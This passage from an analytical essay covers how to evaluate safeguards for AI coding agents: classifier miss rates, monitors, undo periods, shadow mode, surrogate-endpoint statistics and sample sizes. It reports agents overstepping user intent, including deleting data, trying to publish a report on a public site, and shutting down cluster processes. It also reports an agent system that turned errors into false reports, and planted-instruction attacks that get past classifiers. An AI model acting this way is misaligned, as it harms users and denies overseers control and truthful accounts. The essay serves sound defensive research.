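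A safeguard can also detect an action too late to stop it. LLMBase's *OpenAI Coding Agents Monitoring System Tracks Chain-of-Thought for Misalignment* (2026) reports that an internal OpenAI monitor reviews coding sessions within 30 minutes of their completion. These reviews can reveal patterns of misbehaviour, but they can't stop a deletion that takes nine seconds. A sandbox test that records only whether the monitor flagged the run would count the safeguard as successful even though the deletion went through.

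Undo periods create a similar problem. If an agent deletes a file at 6 pm on Friday and someone notices at 9 am on Monday, 63 hours have passed and a 48-hour undo period has expired. If the time until someone notices follows an exponential distribution with a mean of $m$ hours, the share of mistakes that people notice within $W$ hours is

$$1-e^{-W/m}$$

With a 48-hour period, this is 86% if people take a day to notice on average, and 49% if they take three. In a sandbox where software checks the final state as soon as the run ends, it would be 100%. Real delays can be much longer. Wu studied an agent system in continuous use that sometimes turned internal errors into plausible but false reports, and people took between 13 hours and 60 days to discover those failures (*Mechanizing the User's Eye*, 2026).

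Some actions can't be undone, such as sending an email that a customer has already read. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. A classifier blocked the attempt, but if the report had been published, deleting the page would not have removed any copies other people had made. In a sandbox where nobody reads the page, deleting it would look like a complete repair.

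Stops and undos can also work only partially. In another case that Anthropic describes, an agent tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and queued further deletions. Blocking the agent partway through would have left some units running and others not, which can be harder to repair than if all or none had stopped. At Railway, the deletion made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, so the customer could not see that recovery was possible.

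A safeguard may even do nothing without anyone noticing, because one that never acts looks the same from the outside as one that has nothing to act on. Wu built a program to detect the false reports and found ten silent failures in it. In one, the version that was supposed to act on the program's verdicts had no effect.

### Auto mode in tests and in use

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked users to approve each command or file change. Auto mode replaces most of these requests with a classifier. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read files and edit those in its project without a check. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, which receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. A fast filter flags suspicious actions, and a slower stage checks those again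 before blocking any.

Anthropic first tested the classifier on three sets of recorded or generated actions. The classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by employees' agents, and Anthropic treats these blocks as false alarms. It missed 17% of 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. It also missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send confidential data outside the company.

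The real and synthetic sets contain different kinds of danger, so the difference between 17% and 5.7% doesn't measure the gap between real and synthetic tests. The 17% is also uncertain, because it represents about nine misses out of 52 actions, with a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. It may be too low as well, because Anthropic tuned the fast filter using the same 52 actions, and because the set leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic collected the actions from cases where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later.

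In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" has not clearly agreed to overwriting the project's history. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this weakness with 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target or acceptable risk was not. Among the 253 resulting actions that changed something, auto mode missed 81.0% of the dangerous ones.

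Part of the reason was that the classifier never checked edits to files within the project, which made up 36.8% of the actions. Among the actions it checked, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. The coverage gap was widest in clean-up tasks, where agents edited files directly when the expected command-line tool was unavailable. If that tool is usually available on real systems, the test may exaggerate how often agents bypass the classifier this way.

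Later tests add two more results. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for safety, inserted synthetic attacks into recordings of real coding sessions. After Anthropic improved the classifier, it missed 7% of them, down from 12%. In a separate test, it missed 11% of commands that researchers had planted in front of paid testers:

| Dangerous actions | Share that auto mode missed |
|---|---|
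| Synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Apollo's synthetic attacks, after improvements | 7% |
| Planted commands | 11% |
| Real overeager actions | 17% |
| Actions in deliberately ambiguous tasks | 81.0% |

Anthropic changed the classifier between some of these tests, but the tests differ mainly in the actions they cover. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between 17% and 81% to a different workload and don't claim to contradict Anthropic. A forecast for a live service therefore depends on what share of its dangerous actions resemble those in each row of the table.

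These figures also measure single actions, but harm depends on everything an agent does during a run. Auto mode tells a blocked agent to find a safer way and stops the agent after three blocks in a row. If an agent made three dangerous attempts and the classifier independently had a 17% chance of missing each one, the chance that at least one would get through is $1-0.83^3$, or 43%. Most blocked agents probably don't keep trying like this, but a test on isolated actions can't show how many do.

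### The closest thing to a paired result

The planted commands come from the closest available attempt to measure one safeguard in both settings. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers to work in a test environment and replaced one of each tester's approval requests with a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers also became less careful over a session, refusing about 17% of the commands early on but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

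The company then compared the two kinds of review in real use by having a model grade sessions from May and June 2026. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

| | Manual approval | Auto mode | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted commands allowed | 86.4% | 11.0% | 87% |
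| Flagged live sessions with serious unrequested harm | 6.3% | 2.4% | 62% |

Both results favour auto mode, but the 87% in the test and the 62% in live sessions measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that the benefit shrank in practice. Users chose their own mode in the live sessions, so the people and tasks may have differed between modes. The live comparison also covers only flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report what share of each mode's sessions was flagged. Suppose the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, perhaps because auto mode sessions ran for longer. Serious harm would then occur in at least 0.063% of all manual sessions and at least 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, so auto mode could be slightly worse overall.

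The testers' results may not carry over to ordinary users either. The testers had no code of their own to lose, which could have made them careless, but they also knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful. In real use, people approve 97% of requests, but most requests are probably safe, so the high rate doesn't prove that people are careless.

Manual approval is also only one possible baseline for judging auto mode. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with approval requests turned off, and auto mode probably helps those users more. Others may replace careful review with auto mode, which is arguably a step backwards for them, according to Anthropic's earlier account.

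A safeguard can also change how much people use an agent. Anthropic reports that business users who adopted auto mode produced about 25% more pull requests, or proposed code changes. If a safeguard cut harm per run by 40% but led people to start 25% more runs, total harm would fall by only 25%.

### Data on other safeguards

OpenAI has a similar system for its programming agent, Codex. Codex works inside a restricted area of the user's computer, and a second agent called Auto-review judges requests to act outside it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that Auto-review approved 99.1% of these requests in real internal use. It refused 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of synthetic attacks that planted malicious instructions in material the agent read.

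The live figure measures how rarely Auto-review interrupts harmless work, while the synthetic figures measure how much danger it catches. Anthropic's first account has almost the same division, except for its 52 real overeager actions. Tests are divided this way because dangerous actions are rare in ordinary use. In OpenAI's illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions, Auto-review examined 720 and refused seven. Trębacz and colleagues say they tested safety on partly synthetic data because internal activity contains too few possibly dangerous cases.

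A low harm rate does not by itself show that a safeguard works, as an independent test commissioned by Anthropic illustrates. Trajectory Labs tried 72 planted-instruction attacks ten times each against several agents. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models with auto mode on, but without it, an average of only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models. The models already resisted nearly every attack, so the test could hardly measure what auto mode added. A safeguard's effect was easier to measure on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where Auto-review cut successful attacks from 19.03% to 5.83%, a reduction of 69%.

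That 69% is well below the 99.3% in OpenAI's own test, though the attacks and software versions differed. Auto-review also checks only requests to leave the restricted area. An attack that works without such a request would count as a success in Trajectory Labs' test but would not appear in a test of Auto-review's verdicts.

A safeguard's results can change just as much between two sandboxes. *Owner-Harm* (Zhang and Jiang, 2026) tested a system that checks agents' actions against written rules, then asks a language model about unclear cases. It caught all 176 harmful scenarios in AgentHarm, a benchmark of generic crimes such as writing malware. In AgentDojo, where planted instructions make the agent act against its own user, it stopped only 4 of 27 attacks. The rules were designed to detect dangerous system commands, but the AgentDojo attacks used ordinary tools for sending money and email.

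No published study appears to have measured the effects of several safeguards both in sandboxes and on live services and correlated the two. Anthropic's figures provide only one imperfect pair of sandbox and live results, which is too few to calculate a correlation.

### What shadow mode can and cannot show

In shadow mode, a safeguard runs on live activity and records its verdicts without acting on them. This is the safest way to see how the safeguard handles real tasks, and it is good at finding false alarms. Wu's detector raised a systematic false alarm on its first shadow run. After Wu corrected it, the detector raised no others during the planned 26-day shadow period.

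The term has more than one meaning. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, it means that a new controller records what it would have done while the old one stays in control. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) applies the term to agents that work on real inputs while software blocks every change they try to make. This protects the service completely, but the agent's situation soon becomes artificial because nothing it writes or sends takes effect.

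A safeguard in shadow mode doesn't interfere with the agent's actions, so it can't show what the agent would have done after being blocked. The agent might have asked the user, found a safer method or tried to do the same thing in another way. Shadow mode also can't test whether a stop would have arrived in time or whether an undo would have worked. Nor can it show how people will behave once they rely on the safeguard. They may read the agent's plans less carefully or give it riskier jobs.

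Missed dangers are hard to count as well, because nobody reviews most of the actions that a safeguard approves. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous and the safeguard misses 17% of those, reviewers would have to read nearly 6,000 approved actions to find one miss. They can find misses much faster by focusing on actions that the fast filter flagged and the slower stage then approved. In Anthropic's tests, the filter missed 6.6% of the overeager actions and the complete system missed 17%, so the other 10.4 percentage points must come from this group. On ordinary traffic, the group is only about 8% of actions but would contain about 60% of the misses, if the test figures hold there. Reviewers could read most of the group and a small random sample of the rest, then weight the results to correct for the different sampling rates.

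Even turning a safeguard on in a live service may not show whether it works. When Wu's detector began acting on its verdicts, it raised no alerts in 12 days. Wu had committed in advance to reporting its live accuracy as undefined if this happened, and did so. There may have been no failures to detect, or the detector may have missed some. A miss is plausible because the detector had caught all six known failures in earlier tests but none of four unfamiliar ones.

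### Predicting live effects from sandbox effects

Medical researchers face a similar problem when a cancer trial would need many years to show whether a treatment prolongs life. They look for a surrogate, an earlier result that can stand in for survival. A safeguard's effect in a sandbox would be a surrogate for its effect on live services.

Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, separate two easily confused questions: whether patients who do well on the surrogate outcome also do well in the long run, and whether treatments that improve the surrogate also improve the final outcome. Researchers can answer the second only by comparing treatments' effects on both outcomes across several randomised trials.

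The main example is breast cancer that doctors treat with drugs before surgery. Patients with no detectable cancer left after the drugs have less than half the risk of a later relapse or similar event that other patients have (a hazard ratio of 0.44). Across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, however, a treatment's effect on remaining cancer barely predicted its effect on that risk. The $R^2$, the share of variation in the effects on risk that the effects on remaining cancer account for, was 0.03. For another surrogate in a different breast cancer setting, the $R^2$ was 0.85.

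The same thing could happen with safeguards. Agents that do more damage in a sandbox might also do more damage in live use, but this would not show that a safeguard which prevents sandbox damage prevents live damage. The reasons that Buyse and colleagues give have close parallels:

- A treatment may affect survival in ways that the surrogate misses, such as a lethal side effect. A safeguard may interrupt a live database change halfway through and cause damage that the sandbox doesn't record.
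- A patient's general health may influence both outcomes. A cautious agent may do well in both settings whatever the safeguard contributes.
- Doctors may treat patients more aggressively after a poor early result. A company may add human review to a safeguard that did badly in the sandbox, so that its live results look fine.

To apply the method, researchers would treat each combination of a safeguard and a service as one trial. They would calculate the effect on a logarithmic scale, $\ln(h_{\text{off}}/h_{\text{on}})$, which is zero if the safeguard does nothing. In the opening example it is 2.30 in the sandbox and 0.51 on the live service. If a count is zero, the logarithm is undefined, and a common remedy is to add half an event to each count, as Williams and colleagues did when they compared forecast and observed rates of misbehaviour. Writing $A_j$ for the true sandbox effect of combination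 $j$ and $B_j$ for its true live effect, the model is

$$B_j = \gamma_0 + \gamma_1 A_j + \varepsilon_j$$

where $\varepsilon_j$ is the part of the live effect that the sandbox can't predict.

Researchers observe only estimates of $A_j$ and $B_j$. Error in the sandbox estimates makes the slope of an ordinary regression too small, by 20% if the error accounts for a fifth of the variation in those estimates. More sandbox runs can reduce this error cheaply. Error in the live estimates doesn't bias the slope, but it makes the sandbox look like a worse predictor than it is, and reducing it takes more live runs, which are expensive. A model that treats both effects as estimates with known errors can allow for both kinds of error. It also has to allow for shared errors if several safeguards on one service are compared against the same runs.

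The relationship between sandbox and live results may differ between kinds of safeguard. *A Bayesian hierarchical meta-analytic method for modelling surrogate relationships* (2019) addresses the equivalent problem for classes of drugs. A similar model could fit separate lines for classifiers, approval steps and undo periods, but partly link them so that results from the other kinds improve the estimate for a kind with few results.

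The most practical output is what *Evaluation of Minimal Residual Disease as a Surrogate for Progression-Free Survival* (2026) calls the surrogate threshold effect. For safeguards, this is the smallest sandbox effect that predicts any live benefit at all. Suppose the fitted line is $B = -0.1 + 0.5A$ and the standard error of a new prediction is 0.35 (again invented). The lower end of the 95% prediction interval is above zero when

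$$-0.1 + 0.5A - 1.96 \times 0.35 > 0$$

or when $A$ is above 1.57, which is a sandbox reduction of 79%. A safeguard that cut sandbox harm by 70% would not pass. One that cut it by 90% would pass, with a predicted live reduction of 65% and an interval from 31% to 82%.

Measuring this requires more data than anyone seems to have published. *Validation of Minimal Residual Disease as Surrogate Endpoint for Event-Free Survival* says that the method for validating a surrogate endpoint needs at least ten trials. The researchers had only two large ones, so they grouped the hospitals by region and analysed the groups as 28 smaller trials. A company with few services could divide its customers by region or type of account in the same way. But the divisions would share the same software, so the results would be weak evidence about a different service.

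### How many runs rare harms need

To detect a difference between two rates of harm with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs approximately

$$n = \frac{7.85\,\big[h_{\text{off}}(1-h_{\text{off}})+h_{\text{on}}(1-h_{\text{on}})\big]}{(h_{\text{off}}-h_{\text{on}})^2}$$

runs. The required number rises steeply as harm becomes rarer:

| Harm with safeguard off | Harm with safeguard on | Runs needed in each group |
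|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | 44 |
| 1.0% | 0.6% | 7,800 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 in 1,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 in 10,000 | 471,000 |

A company could finish the first test in an afternoon, but the third needs 94,000 live runs in total. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost an average of $7.51 per task on ClawBench, and at that rate the model fees alone would be about $700,000. However, a company whose customers already use the agent would be paying for those runs anyway.

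Even with 47,000 runs in each group, the result would be rough. Researchers would expect about 47 harmful runs without the safeguard and 24 with it, an estimated reduction of 50% with a 95% interval from about 18% to 70%. Runs by the same user also tend to resemble each other, so each one adds less information. If each user contributed 20 runs with a correlation of 0.05 between them, the study would need nearly twice as many runs.

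Sometimes the harm a safeguard is meant to prevent doesn't occur in the test at all. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents with a file of written rules, and the rate on its main measure was zero in the baseline group. No safeguard can lower a rate of zero, so the result can't distinguish a useful safeguard from a useless one.

Near misses are dangerous actions that did no lasting harm, because something stopped them or the agent was lucky. They are more common than lasting harm, so counting them can show sooner whether a safeguard works. If dangerous actions occurred in 2% of runs and a safeguard halved the share that reached the service, about 2,300 runs with the safeguard and as many without it would be enough to detect the reduction.

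The definition of a near miss has to be the same in both groups. A safeguard that turns accidents into blocked attempts makes the service safer but raises the number of near misses, so a simple count would make it look harmful. Reviewers should instead count the dangerous actions that reached the service, without knowing which group each run came from. This count still doesn't capture the benefit of an undo period, which works only after the action. Most near misses may also be minor mistakes that rarely lead to serious harm, so researchers would need to check near-miss counts against real accidents.

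### A study that could answer the question

A useful study would test several kinds of safeguard, such as a classifier, an approval step, restricted credentials and delayed deletion, on several services, such as email, code, payments and storage. Four safeguards on eight services would give 32 combinations, or somewhat fewer because not every safeguard suits every service. Each service needs one group of runs without the new safeguards and one group for each safeguard. Detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1.0% to 0.6% would take about 312,000 live runs in total. A large provider may be able to do this, but harms that occur in 1 in 1,000 runs would require nearly 1.9 million.

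Researchers would match sandbox tasks to live ones and use the same agent version, permissions and definition of harm in both. They would also need to record signs that the agent had recognised a test. They would fix their analysis in advance, as Wu did, to avoid choosing a convenient one afterwards.

Researchers could begin live testing in test accounts on the real services, using actions they know how to reverse. A script can delete 100 test files or send 100 messages to the researchers' own addresses, so they don't need to wait for an agent to make a mistake. They can then record how long the safeguard takes to act and how much they can restore. This test takes little effort, and it would have revealed the difference between Railway's dashboard and its API. It would also detect a safeguard that is switched on but does nothing.

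The next step would be shadow mode, which would show how often dangerous actions arise in ordinary use and, with enough human review, what share of them the safeguard detects. Combining these figures with the test-account results in the formula for $h_{\text{on}}$ gives a first forecast of the live effect. The forecast would still assume that agents don't try something else when blocked.

Only a staged release can check that assumption. Researchers would switch the safeguard on for a small, randomly chosen share of accounts, then for more if nothing went wrong. Randomising whole accounts is better than randomising single runs, because users and agents may change their habits once the safeguard is on. Random assignment also avoids the main weakness of Anthropic's live data, where users chose their own mode.

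Finally, the researchers would fit the model on six of the eight services. They would then predict the live effects on the other two from the sandbox alone and publish those predictions before collecting the live results. If the predictions failed, a company could still correct its sandbox estimates with some live results, as robot labs do, but it could not rely on the sandbox for a new service.

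### Withholding a safeguard, and testing it again

A randomised study leaves some people without a safeguard that might have protected them. In the study with 47,000 runs in each group, about 24 of the 47 harmful runs in the unprotected group would have ended safely with the safeguard on. Withholding the safeguard is easier to justify when researchers don't know whether it helps. A safeguard may also do harm, for instance by blocking an urgent payment, so switching it on for everyone is not necessarily the cautious choice.

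Several choices reduce the risk to accounts that don't have the new safeguard during the study. The comparison group can keep its existing protection, so that the study measures what the new safeguard adds. Irreversible actions, such as publishing confidential data, can stay blocked in both groups. A company can also release the safeguard to accounts in random order, so that every account eventually gets it and those still waiting provide the comparison. Stopping rules can end the study early once the benefit is clear.

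Account owners can consent to a live test, but the people who receive an agent's emails or depend on its code usually can't. When a harm would fall mainly on those people, planted actions and test accounts are better than waiting for real accidents, even though they give weaker evidence about ordinary use.

A valid result may also stop holding over time. In advanced colorectal cancer, one surrogate had an $R^2$ of 0.98 in ten early trials and 0.46 in a later analysis of 22 trials. Buyse and colleagues give this as an example of how a surrogate can weaken as new treatments become available. Safeguards change much faster than cancer treatments. When Anthropic published its comparison with Auto-review, it noted that OpenAI had released a new version the week before, which could change the results.

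Repeating a study of 94,000 runs after every update would be impractical. A company could instead repeat the scripted tests whenever a service changes its API, permissions or undo period, and return to shadow mode when the agent or the classifier changes. It would need a new live comparison if those checks gave clearly different results, or if the agent gained a way to act that the safeguard had never covered.
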